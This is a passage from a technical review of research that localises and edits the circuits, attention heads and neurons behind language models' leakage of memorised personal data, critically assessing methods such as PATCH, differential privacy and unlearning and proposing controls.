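Rai and colleagues propose a remedy that would be easy to try on the court records. They group prompts with similar edge scores, which requires no labels, and find a circuit for each group instead of averaging the scores over all prompts. Researchers could then check whether the personal details that a model reproduces fall into different groups from those it doesn't. If both kinds were spread evenly over the groups, the scores would probably not reflect memorisation.

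### Circuits in models with privacy defences

Hughes and colleagues report in their abstract that leakage circuits persist in models with privacy defences. They compared circuits across models with different defences and measured how many nodes and edges the circuits shared.

One defence, differential privacy (DP), limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. During training, the program caps how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise. A number called epsilon measures the strength of the guarantee, and a lower epsilon gives stronger protection. Apart from a small allowance, including a particular example can make any outcome of training at most e^epsilon times as likely. That factor is 2.7 for an epsilon of 1 and nearly 3,000 for an epsilon of 8. The researchers tried epsilons of 8, 4 and 1. Another defence, scrubbing, replaces the tagged details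 with a masking token before training.

The circuits may persist because the defences leave the path of the leak intact and only reduce how much passes along it. Hughes and colleagues interpret the result this way, which is why they edit the circuit directly. Alternatively, the path may never have been specific to memorised data. A model that has memorised no names from the records still has to process names, and a circuit for that purpose would survive any defence that left the model able to write normal text.

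The amount of leakage in the defended models could help decide between these explanations. With an epsilon of 8, recall in GPT-2 medium fell only from 7.0% to 6.1%, well within the variation between runs, so a leakage circuit should persist there. In Llama-3.2-1B, recall fell from 2.9% to 0.5%. If the circuits reflect memorised data, the original and defended circuits should be less alike in Llama than in GPT-2 medium. If they are about equally alike in both, the general explanation becomes more plausible. The comparison would need the scores as well as the selected edges, since a percentile cut always returns the same share of edges.

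Scrubbed models offer an even better test because their fine-tuning text contained almost no names, only those the tagger missed. If EAP-IG finds much the same name circuit in a scrubbed model as in one trained on the full text, that circuit can't depend on memorised names from the records.

Hughes and colleagues searched for circuits using the training data, but the differential privacy guarantee covers only the training itself, not this search. For users who need a strict guarantee, they recommend finding the circuit with a separate dataset. This recommendation also fits the general explanation better, because it would work only if names from other documents led to the same edges, and such edges are probably involved in processing names of all kinds.

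The general explanation seems more likely on the present evidence. It explains why the circuits persist and why faithfulness is high in models that leak little, without assuming a special path for memorised data. It is also compatible with a real effect on leakage, because memorised names may have to pass through the same edges as other names.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful controls for settling this question would be the model before fine-tuning and names absent from its training text. Both would also help to justify a threshold. Hughes and colleagues already had the original models and had generated millions of tokens from them, so the first control would take little extra work.

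Faithfulness could well be high in the original models, since the arithmetic circuits of Wang and colleagues were all at least 77.5% faithful before fine-tuning. The important comparison is between the edges that have high scores before and after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that edges changed two to three times as much as nodes during fine-tuning, so comparing only attention heads could miss most of the change.

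A change in the edges would not be enough to show memorisation, because fine-tuning also teaches a model the style and vocabulary of court judgments, so the control with unseen names is needed too. The researchers could take these names from the validation and test sets, which they tagged along with the training set. They would have to remove names that also occur in the training set, such as those of judges who sat in many cases.

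Hughes and colleagues searched for circuits on the training data and report no separate set for checking them. Wang and colleagues kept 20% of each dataset out of fine-tuning and used it for the circuit analysis. A study of memorised data would best use three sets of passages: some training passages to find the circuit, other training passages to measure its faithfulness, and unseen passages as the control.

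The two controls are most informative in combination. For each edge, a researcher could calculate

D = (fine-tuned, seen − fine-tuned, unseen) − (original, seen − original, unseen),

where each term is the edge's average score for one model and one set of names. "Seen" names are those in the fine-tuning text. The second bracket removes differences that already existed between the two sets, for example because one contains more famous people. Two invented edges show how this works:

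| Edge | Fine-tuned, seen | Fine-tuned, unseen | Original, seen | Original, unseen | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The present method uses only the first column, so it would rank A above B. But A scores nearly as high for names the model has never seen, and its score rose by a similar amount for both sets, which could happen if fine-tuning had simply made the model better at legal prose. B has a lower score but a much stronger connection with the training names. An even more precise comparison would divide the seen names into those the model can complete from a passage and those it can't, because the model may not have memorised every name in its training text.

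## What happens to leakage when the selected edges are removed

Hughes and colleagues searched for leakage circuits to edit them. Their defence, PATCH (Privacy-Aware Targeted Circuit Patching), disables only the edges that score highly for all three of names, locations and "race". They then repeated the leakage test to see how much personal data the model still leaks.

### Disabling an edge

An edge carries the output z_u of node u into the input of node v. To disable it, a program can subtract z_u from that input and add a replacement r:

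new input of v = old input of v − z_u + r

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* gives this formula for patching, where r is u's output on the corrupted prompt. In zero ablation r is 0, and in mean ablation r is u's average output over many texts. Suppose v's input is (5, 3), of which u contributes (2, 1), and u's average output is (1.5, 1). Zero ablation changes the input to (3, 2), and mean ablation changes it to (4.5, 3). *Circuit Breaking* (2023) suggests that the average replaces missing information better than zero does, because it is the best general estimate of what u would have sent.

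An edge is one term in a sum and has no weight of its own, although Hughes and colleagues describe zero ablation as "setting edge weights to zero". The receiving head's query matrix multiplies the whole sum, so changing that matrix would affect what the head takes from every sender. Changing the output matrix of the sender, u, would affect every node that u feeds. Cutting a single edge therefore normally requires extra code that intervenes while the model runs.

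The paper does not describe how the edges are removed. If the program works in the usual way, the stored weights stay unchanged, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the edit. This is compatible with the attack Hughes and colleagues consider, in which the attacker can only send prompts and read the output. But a drop in leakage would then not show whether the weights still hold the names.

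### Leakage and perplexity

Hughes and colleagues ran the same empty-prompt attack as before, three times per model. At each step the program chooses among the 40 most likely tokens, so a name whose first token drops from 40th to 41st place cannot start at that point, even if the token's probability has barely changed.

To check that the edited model still works, they measure its perplexity on the test set of the court records. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

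They compare PATCH with DP training and with APNEAP, a method that finds and edits individual neurons. These are the results for the two models with the most complete figures for PATCH:

| Defence | GPT-2 medium: recall | GPT-2 medium: perplexity | GPT-2 large: recall | GPT-2 large: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 8.7 | 10.9% | 9.1 |
| APNEAP | 4.5% | 8.8 | 7.1% | at most 1 higher |
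| DP, epsilon 8 | 6.1% | 14.9 | 5.4% | 12.0 |
| DP, epsilon 4 | 1.0% | 15.9 | 2.8% | 12.7 |
| DP, epsilon 1 | 3.0% | 16.4 | 2.0% | 15.0 |
| PATCH | 1.2% | about 10 | 1.8% | at most 1 higher |

On these two models, PATCH looks clearly better than the alternatives. It leaks about as little as strict DP and raises perplexity far less. The measurements are noisy, though. For GPT-2 medium, recall was higher with an epsilon of 1 than with an epsilon of 4, although 1 is the stricter setting.

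DP also does much better on Qwen3-1.7B. With an epsilon of 1, recall fell from 5.2% to 0.5%, while perplexity rose only from 11.9 to 13.5. This result is close to PATCH's on GPT-2 medium, and DP provides a formal privacy guarantee.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures. The abstract says PATCH reduces recall by up to 65%, and Hughes and colleagues kept that number in the version published in March 2026. The results section says 80–86%, which fits the figures for GPT-2 medium and large. A later passage gives a reduction of about 1.5–8%, presumably in percentage points, but recall for GPT-2 large fell from 10.9% to 1.8%, which is about 9 points.

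The precision figures have a similar problem. Hughes and colleagues report relative reductions of 40–90% and give Llama-3.2-1B as an example, where precision goes from "60% to 0.5". The reduction is 99% if "0.5" means 0.5% and 17% if it means 50%, and both are outside the stated range.

PATCH can also be applied on top of DP. In GPT-2 small, this lowered recall from 2.3% with DP alone to below 0.5% and raised perplexity from 18.3 to 19.5. In Llama-3.2-1B, recall came close to zero, but perplexity reached 32. Perplexity for DP alone is given as 27 in the paper's text but 15.7 in its table, so PATCH either raised it by about a fifth or more than doubled it. The combined model also loses the strict DP guarantee, because the search for edges uses the private training data again.

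Hughes and colleagues tried zero and mean ablation with both the 95% and the 99% cut. No combination was best in every case, and the type of ablation made no consistent difference. In GPT-2 small, the 99% cut raised perplexity more than the 95% cut for the same gain in privacy, while in GPT-2 large it performed well and in the Qwen3 models the two cuts were about equal. The result for GPT-2 small is odd because the 99% cut disables only a subset of the edges that the 95% cut disables. If the scores ranked edges well by their role in leakage, the stricter cut should give a better trade-off between privacy and perplexity.

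### Memorised names or all names?

Recall would fall if the edit stopped the model from producing memorised names, but also if it made the model write fewer names of any kind. Precision helps to tell these apart, because recall and precision together determine how much personal data the model wrote in total. If the training text contains 1,000 details and recall is 10%, the output includes 100 of them. If precision is 40%, the output contains 250 details, 150 of which are not from the training text.

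Applying this to GPT-2 large gives the following estimates, assuming that both measures count each distinct detail once. Hughes and colleagues do not state this model's precision after PATCH alone, so the table shows both ends of the range they report.

| Details in the output, per 1,000 in the training text | From the training text | Not from it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 109 | 164 | 40% |
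| PATCH, if precision falls by 40% | 18 | 57 | 24% |
| PATCH, if precision falls by 90% | 18 | 432 | 4% |
| DP alone (epsilon 8) | 54 | 74 | 42% |
| DP and PATCH | 10 | 2–3 | 80% |

An edit that removed only memorised details would lower the first column and leave the second near 164. Precision would then fall to about 10%, a relative drop of 75%. This is within the reported range, so PATCH alone may be fairly specific in some models. But at the lower end of the range, it would also have removed about two-thirds of the details that were never in the training text. At the upper end, their number would have more than doubled, perhaps because the damaged model garbles names.

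The results are much clearer with DP. PATCH reduced personal details from the training text by about 80% and all other personal details by about 97%. Most of the details the model still produced were real. Hughes and colleagues warn about this rise in precision because an attacker who gets a name out of the model can be fairly sure that it is genuine.

The edit could also make all names less likely while raising perplexity only slightly, because names are a small share of the text. Suppose names make up 3% of the tokens, and an edit makes each of those tokens 33 times less likely while leaving all others unchanged. The average loss per token rises by 0.03 × ln 33, or about 0.105, which raises perplexity from 9 to only about 10. A model could therefore become nearly unable to write any name, memorised or not, with only the rise in perplexity reported for GPT-2 medium. Measuring perplexity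 separately on test-set names that never occur in the training set would show whether this happened.

### Random edges and targeted prompts

The drop in leakage shows that the selected edges influence the output. Hughes and colleagues would need to disable the same number of other edges and find a smaller drop to show that the selected edges have a special role. They report no such comparison.

The paper also does not report how many edges PATCH disables, but the overlaps allow a rough estimate for GPT-2 small. If each set contains 5% of all edges, or 1,625, the name set shares about 912 edges with the location set and 1,054 with the "race" set. All three sets must then share at least 341 edges and at most about 895, the smallest pairwise overlap. A control would therefore disable several hundred edges, or 1–3% of the network.

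*Circuit Condensation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the indirect-object task, in models trained further to concentrate the task in fewer edges. Median accuracy was 0.52 after cutting the whole circuit and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. A similar gap in leakage would show that the scores pick out influential edges, but not that those edges are specific to personal data. Random edges are a weak comparison because most edges have little effect. A stricter test would compare the selected edges with edges that score highly for impersonal details in the court records.

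The other missing test is a targeted prompt, since Hughes and colleagues report leakage only for empty prompts. With an empty prompt, a memorised detail comes out only if the model happens to generate the right context first. An attacker who knows part of a judgment can supply that context. If PATCH merely makes the model less likely to produce names unprompted, the leak could return when the prompt contains the sentence leading up to one.

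### Pruning heads without looking for memorisation

A pruning experiment shows why a control matters. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads that a model did not need for ordinary text and then checked the effect on memorised passages. They multiplied each head's output by a gate of 0 or 1. They trained only the gates, penalising each head left on and any worsening in the model's predictions of Wikipedia articles. The procedure did not target memorisation.

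They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduced the following 32 exactly. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random, five times per model.

| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Memorised passages before | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
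| After removing redundant heads | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| After removing random heads | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| Perplexity before | 10.1 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| After removing redundant heads | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| After removing random heads | 146.8 | 18.3 | 17.2 |

Removing redundant heads cut verbatim reproduction by 83–91% and slightly improved perplexity. Memorised output can therefore fall sharply, with little harm to the model's performance, even when nobody has located the source of the leakage. Hughes and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that leakage is localised. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose heads with a different benchmark, they got a different set, and removing it also suppressed memorised passages. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads.

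The comparison with court records is limited because PATCH disables a much smaller part of the network and exact reproduction of 32 tokens is easily disrupted. If a disturbance leaves each token with a 93% chance of being correct, only about 10% of 32-token passages survive, compared with 80% of three-token names. Pruning might therefore do far less to stop a model from leaking names than from reproducing 32-token passages.

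The pruning also appears to have affected memorised text more than other text. In GPT-2 XL, the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens fell from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised passages and only from 2.0 to 1.8 on others. But memorised passages are also the easiest for the model to predict, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro had no set of equally predictable passages that the model had not memorised.

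### Privacy neurons

In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for personal data in individual neurons, the single entries of a layer's internal vectors. They trained an on-off switch for every neuron of GPT-Neo, an open model, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training alternated between making personal data less likely and keeping the text as a whole likely, and a penalty limited the number of neurons switched off. They used the same court records as Hughes and colleagues, and emails from the energy company Enron.

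The neurons they found were spread almost evenly across the layers and made up a much higher share of MLP layers than of the queries, keys and values of attention heads. Hughes and colleagues chart only attention heads, so their results cannot confirm or contradict this. Switching off about 3.5% of neurons brought the model's accuracy on personal data close to zero, but accuracy on other text began to fall once more than 2% were switched off.

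Chen and colleagues therefore settled on a smaller set. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it had these effects on the share of tokens predicted correctly:

| | Personal data: before | Personal data: after | Other text: before | Other text: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court records | 63.3% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 74.7% |
| Enron emails | 52.2% | 17.7% | 67.1% | 63.2% |

This is better evidence of specificity than PATCH offers. The targeted prompts either contained the text before a detail in the court records or asked for the name or email address of a particular person. Chen and colleagues also ran their search on random text. The neurons it found overlapped less with the neurons for personal data than the neurons for different kinds of personal data overlapped with each other.

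The neurons may handle names in general rather than only memorised ones. In one published example, the original model continues a court record with the names of witnesses, while the edited model writes "the" where the names should be. Chen and colleagues do not compare memorised names with unfamiliar ones, so a model that had lost its ability to write any names would also pass their test.

APNEAP, the neuron method that Hughes and colleagues used for comparison, was designed to address a side effect of such edits. Wu, Dong and colleagues found in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* that protecting some private information can make other private information more likely to leak. They call this the privacy seesaw and attribute it mainly to the amount of data the edit targets and the number of neurons it changes.

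PATCH could also expose some types of personal data while protecting others. Hughes and colleagues suggest that editing whole nodes has this effect because the edges for different types overlap little. PATCH avoids part of the problem by choosing edges that matter for all three of its types. But any increase in leakage would most likely appear in types of data that played no part in the selection, such as dates of birth or professions, and Hughes and colleagues tested leakage only for names, locations and "race".

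### Suppressed or erased

Research on unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, also has to establish what a change in output proves. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, note that attackers can often recover supposedly erased knowledge with a little extra training or by manipulating activations. They propose a test of the model's internals that requires three versions: a full model trained on all the data, a reference model never trained on the data to be forgotten, and the unlearned model.

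1. Run the full model on a sentence that contains the detail, and record the log-probability it gives to the detail.
2. At one layer, replace its activations with those of the reference model, and measure how far the log-probability falls. The reference model lacks the knowledge, so a large drop means that the full model's activations at this layer carry it.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model.
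4. Divide the drop in step 3 by the drop in step 2, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Average over the layers where step 2 produced a noticeable drop, giving more weight to those with larger drops.

If the reference activations lower the log-probability by 2.0 and the unlearned model's activations lower it by 0.5, the layer scores 0.25. This means the full model can still recover most of the detail from the unlearned model's activations, whatever the unlearned model would output.

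Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models trained on a set of invented biographical facts and 30 that were not. When they compared a random model from each group, the score ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. They also found that, after unlearning, some models' activations still held knowledge that other tests had missed.

The same test would suit PATCH. The reference could be a model fine-tuned on the court records without certain people's cases, and the "unlearned" model would be the one fine-tuned on all the records, with the selected edges disabled. A low score for those people's names would mean that PATCH keeps the names from reaching the output but leaves them in the model.

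### Using EAP-IG to choose which weights to change

If a circuit shows where knowledge is stored, retraining the weights in that circuit should remove the knowledge better than retraining other weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this for hazardous knowledge. It is the strongest case so far for using EAP-IG to choose which weights to retrain, although it does not involve personal data.

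They start from a practical problem. Companies usually compress a model before releasing it by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. Unlearning methods tend to spread their changes thinly over billions of weights, and changes much smaller than the distance between levels disappear in the rounding, which can bring the knowledge back. Sadhu and colleagues therefore make larger changes to fewer weights:

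1. Score the edges with EAP-IG on 50 questions the model should forget.
2. Rank the MLP layers by the total absolute score of their incoming edges, and select the few highest.
3. Retrain only those layers to give worse answers to the questions, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions on general questions close to the original.
4. Enlarge any change that would be too small to survive the rounding.

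The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The test was repeated with randomly chosen layers and with the lowest-ranking layers.

| Layers retrained | Questions to forget | Questions to keep | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 76.3% | 60.3% |
| Highest EAP-IG scores | 43.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
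| Random | 50.0% | 47.1% | 47.0% |
| Lowest EAP-IG scores | 55.1% | 44.1% | 45.1% |

Random layers produced about four-fifths as much forgetting as the layers EAP-IG selected, so a drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence that EAP-IG had found the right layers. The damage elsewhere is more informative, because with the selected layers the model lost more accuracy on the questions to forget than on those to keep, and lost little general knowledge. With random layers, it lost slightly more on the questions to keep. Rounding the weights afterwards reduced accuracy on the questions to forget to 39.0%.

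Sadhu and colleagues also ran EAP-IG again after retraining and found that the original circuit's scores had changed more than when they retrained randomly chosen layers. This result is less convincing because they had used the same scores to choose which layers to retrain. They also compared against only one random selection. Their prompt pairs swap a correct answer for a wrong one within the prompt, so, as with the court records, it is unclear whether the scores measure recall.

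Sadhu and colleagues present the result as a rebuttal of *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and others, 2025), which they describe as reporting negative results for using gradients to choose where to unlearn. They argue that EAP-IG is a stricter criterion because it measures causal effects. But EAP-IG only estimates those effects, and it also uses gradients, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. Leaked names appear in free text, and Sadhu and colleagues note that the earlier paper tested free text while they used mainly multiple-choice questions.

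Their one test on free text used memorised passages from the Harry Potter books. The method reduced the model's memorisation score from 0.365 to 0.005, but four methods that change weights throughout the model reduced it to 0.013 or lower, three of them to zero. The model's general knowledge score was only slightly higher with the selected layers, at 59.1% compared with 53.9–57.5% for the other four methods.

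## What other studies say about attention heads and memorised text

Other researchers have looked for the components behind memorised text in general, mostly whole passages from pre-training, the first round of training on general text. Several found attention heads that a model needs to recite memorised text. However, some of these studies examined only heads, and the studies that looked at the weights point mainly to MLP layers as where the text is stored.

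### Circuits for starting and continuing to recite

The study most similar to the court-record study is *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. Lasy, Knees and Woltran applied EAP-IG to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with public training text. They gave the model 50-token excerpts from Wikipedia articles and kept the 4,047 passages for which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

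To find where the model leaves the memorised text, they shortened each prompt until the continuation stopped resembling the original. They measured the resemblance with BLEU, a score based on shared short word sequences, and used a threshold of 0.3. At that point the model's preferred next token differs from the one in the training text. They built two sets of prompt pairs around this token:

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
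|---|---|---|
| Starting to recite | "… is a South Korean fencer": the training text has a full stop next, but the model prefers "who" | "… is a South Korean sprinter", from a passage the model has not memorised: it continues with a full stop |
| Continuing to recite | "… is a Polish weightlifter.": the model continues with "He", as in the training text | "… is a Polish weightlifter who": the model continues with "competed" |

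They scored the edges using five steps and searched for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Their main test corrupts the circuit, whereas the usual one corrupts everything outside it. A score of 1 means corrupting these edges alone has the same effect as corrupting the whole network. The corruption should make the memorised token more likely in the starting task and less likely in the continuing task. They also ran the reverse test, which copies clean values into a run on the corrupted prompt.

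The smallest circuits had 141 edges for starting memorised text and 14 for continuing it, while random circuits scored close to zero. But the starting circuit needed 3,769 edges when the measure was the memorised token's own score instead of its lead over the model's preferred token.

They then tried each circuit on the other task:

| Circuit | Score on starting | Score on continuing |
|---|---|---|
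| Starting, 141 edges | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Continuing, 14 edges | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Continuing, 78 edges | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Continuing, 141 edges | 0.73 | 0.95 (reverse test) |

Lasy and colleagues conclude that the circuit for starting a recitation can also continue one, but the circuits for continuing cannot start one. Part of the gap comes from size, since the continuing circuit's score rises from 0.41 to 0.73 as it grows to 141 edges. But the larger circuit gets that score almost entirely by lowering the rival token's logit from 13.0 to 9.0. The memorised token's logit barely moves, from 11.7 to 11.8, whereas corrupting the whole network raises it to 13.7.

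Corrupting the circuits also stopped recitation in other kinds of text. In the Enron emails, corrupting the starting circuit cut the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 86% to 3%. Corrupting the whole network left accuracy at 20%, so the smaller intervention did more than remove the difference between the two prompts. Restoring recitation was harder, and in the reverse test the same circuit raised accuracy only from 20% to 52%.

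It is less clear that these circuits have much to do with memory. In the starting task, the corrupted prompt comes from an unmemorised passage that happens to lead to the right token, so patching could transfer an ordinary tendency to end the sentence after "sprinter". In the continuing task, any competent model would predict "He" after a full stop and a verb after "who". The 14 edges may only carry information about whether the text so far ends in a full stop or "who".

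The design would still suit personal data if both continuations were equally grammatical. Suppose a model has memorised that Maria Keller lives at 14 Linden Street. The clean prompt could end with "lives at 14" and the corrupted one with "lives at 27", and the metric could be the score for "Linden". Only the house number would differ, and both numbers would be equally grammatical.

The results from Lasy and colleagues are also relevant to PATCH, which uses zero or mean ablation. When they replaced the values on their starting circuit with zeros or averages, it had much less effect. Doing the same to the continuing circuit left the model producing almost none of the measured tokens, memorised or not. An edge that switches the model between two answers under patching may therefore just damage its output under ablation.

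### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, had already studied the same small model by analysing its weights. They compared 442 paragraphs that the model could complete exactly with 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten tokens right. For each paragraph, they calculated the gradients of the loss, which measure how strongly it depends on each weight. These gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, which the model already predicts well, but were more concentrated in the lower layers.

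The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out from the other components. This head pays most attention to rare words. Across paragraphs, the correlation between its attention to a token and the token's frequency was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In one example, replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt spoiled 45 of the 50 tokens that followed.

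They also retrained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, to make the model forget memorised paragraphs while preserving its other continuations. This worked at least as well as retraining all the weights, while retraining a random 0.1% did not work. This experiment gives better evidence about weights than patching can, but it does not single out the head, because the selected weights were spread over many components. Activation patching also pointed to other parts of the model.

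The head may matter mostly for text the model can work out from the prompt. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' study were computer code, whose strict syntax makes much of the continuation predictable. They trained image-recognition networks to sort passages by their attention patterns in three Pythia models. The best sorting had three groups: unmemorised passages, passages the model could largely guess from the prompt, and passages it had to recall.

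Guessed passages produced distinctive patterns in the lower layers, such as links between repeated phrases. For recalled passages, the most distinctive patterns were in the last layers, where each token attended to the few tokens just before it. Dentan and colleagues did not disable any heads or examine the MLP layers, so their results show where attention differs but can't establish where the model stores the text.

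### Heads shared across kinds of text

A larger comparison found that some heads matter for many kinds of memorised text. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families, including Pythia and three generations of OLMo. They replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and checked how much of a memorised 32-token continuation changed. (Their printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same, which would rank the heads backwards, but this is probably a misprint.)

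One study compared the top 20% of heads across passages and across domains such as code, law and web text. Two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard overlap of about 11%.

| Model | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Heads important in over 90% of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 58% | 46% | 1.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 68% | 15% | 0.1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 88% | 19% | 0.6% |
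| OLMo3-32B | 97% | 22% | 1.4% |

In every model, the important heads overlapped across domains more than expected by chance, but the overlap was usually modest. Only two of Pythia-12B's 1,440 heads were important in over 90% of domains. In Pythia-12B and OLMo2-13B, the two models the researchers examined in detail, the widely shared heads were mostly in the early and middle layers. Patterns across layers were similar within model families but not between them, so the layers that matter in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to those that matter in Llama or Qwen.

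Chen, Han and Miyao take the shared heads as a sign that some components are crucial to memorisation itself. But the head experiment used only memorised passages, so it cannot rule out that these heads are needed for almost any text. Applying the same ablation to equally predictable but unmemorised passages would help settle this.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured how disabling an attention head affects both memorised and unmemorised text. When they set the weights of head 0 in layer 0 of Pythia-1B to zero, the model could recite only six of 64 memorised passages. But the loss on unmemorised passages also rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity. They found no single head with the same effect in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more. This fits the pruning experiment of Chowdhury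 and Batista-Navarro, which suggested that larger models spread memorisation over many heads.

These studies support the claim that attention heads influence recitation, but their results differ on which heads or layers matter most. Most of the experiments changed or measured only attention, so they provide little evidence about whether heads matter more than MLP layers.

### The case for MLP layers as the store

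The most common view is that MLP layers hold memorised content, while attention heads select the relevant part of the prompt and move it to where the MLP layers can use it. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes the MLP layers as the model's long-term memory and attention as a short-term memory of the current text, which the model discards afterwards.

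Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested this division by exchanging weights. They trained small transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, which a model can only memorise because there is no pattern to guess from. The key experiment used models with one attention layer and one MLP block:

1. Train the model on one set of sequences and save its weights.
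2. Train it on a new set until it has forgotten the first.
3. Put the old MLP weights back, but keep the new attention weights.
4. Test the hybrid on the first set, without further training.

The hybrid predicted the old sequences better than chance, so the old MLP weights must have contained information about them. The attention heads had a different role. A simple classifier trained on their output identified which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was processing with more than 80% accuracy, while accuracy using the MLP output stayed well below 50%. Models with their attention weights fixed at zero did not learn the sequences at all.

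This is direct evidence about storage, but recall was above chance rather than complete. Some of the missing information may have been in the old attention weights, or the new attention heads may have passed on the sequence in a form the old MLP could not fully use. Language models also have many more layers.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. Eichin and colleagues simulated training on a memorised passage at different stages of Pythia's training and checked which weight changes would lower the loss on that passage. The MLP layers contributed most, and about twice as much as for unmemorised passages. But when the researchers looked for weights whose removal would stop recitation, most of those they found were in attention layers. In Pythia-1B, setting about 0.002% of the weights to zero was enough. These results would make sense if training stores much of the content in MLP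 layers and the model needs attention to retrieve it, but the attention weights may also store some of it.

For personal data, *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) measured how much each layer added to the residual stream when models reproduced memorised emails. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, attention and MLPs contributed about equally in the first 20 layers, and MLPs contributed more after that. A large contribution doesn't necessarily reflect memorisation, since MLPs may add just as much when the model writes ordinary text. A similar doubt applies to the neuron search by Chen, Hu and colleagues, which found mostly MLP neurons.

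### The case for attention heads as a store

Attention heads contain weight matrices of their own, and a matrix can hold associations. Give each name a vector e and each associated answer a vector u, and add up one product per pair:

W = u_1 e_1ᵀ + u_2 e_2ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Multiplying W by e_1 gives u_1 times e_1 · e_1, plus every other answer vector times the overlap between its name vector and e_1. If the name vectors have length 1 and point in sufficiently different directions, the first term is u_1 and the rest is weak noise, so the nearest answer vector is the right one.

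In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a d × d matrix can store a number of pairs proportional to d², apart from logarithmic factors. They then consider a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens and supply the answer. It can get every answer right if either its attention heads or its MLP layer has enough weights for the number of facts.

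The proof shows only what weights could do, which may differ from what they learn in training. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has about twice as many weights as the 12 heads beside it, so both have room to store content. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) likewise treats any internal weight matrix as a possible associative memory, and notes that with many heads and layers it is hard to predict which will learn a given association. Retraining the model may put the same mechanism in different heads.

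In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) took pairs of prompts with different answers and swapped the values that the attention heads computed. With only the values swapped, models tended to answer as if they had received the other prompt. Dinh and colleagues conclude that values store the content and keys index it. But the experiment tests how heads handle the current prompt, so it doesn't show that they store memorised text. The values depend on both the head's weights and the text the head is reading, and any content in them may come from an earlier MLP layer.

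Examining a head's weights is a more direct test. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) treats each head as a matrix from input tokens to output tokens and counts how often it maps, for example, a country to its capital. If a head's matrix mapped "Keller" to "Linden" without any prompt, that would be strong evidence that the head stored part of the address. The test works best for single-token pairs, and it could miss an association that depends on a first name and surname together.

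### Why a high score fits both accounts

Neither of the two factors in an EAP-IG score shows whether a head supplied the content or only passed it on. Suppose the clean prompt is "Maria Keller lives at" and the corrupted prompt names someone else. There are at least three ways in which a head could help the model produce the address:

| What the head does | Where the address is stored |
|---|---|
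| Moves the name to the last position, where an MLP layer turns it into the address | A later MLP layer |
| Copies the address from the position of the name, where an MLP layer has already retrieved it | An earlier MLP layer |
| Turns the name into the address with its own value and output matrices | The head |

In all three cases, changing the name changes the head's output, and the answer depends on that output, so the head can score highly. Checking whether the head's output contains the address would rule out the first case but would not distinguish the second from the third. Distinguishing them would require a test of the weights, such as moving them between models trained on different people or reading the head's matrix directly.

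### From paragraphs to a name or a number

The model must find the right item from a cue whether it is recalling a memorised paragraph or a memorised name. The distinction between starting and continuing a recitation could therefore apply to names too, but a short name gives the model little to continue. Recalling a surname from a first name may consist almost entirely of choosing one token, so a circuit that sustains a 50-token recitation might play no part.

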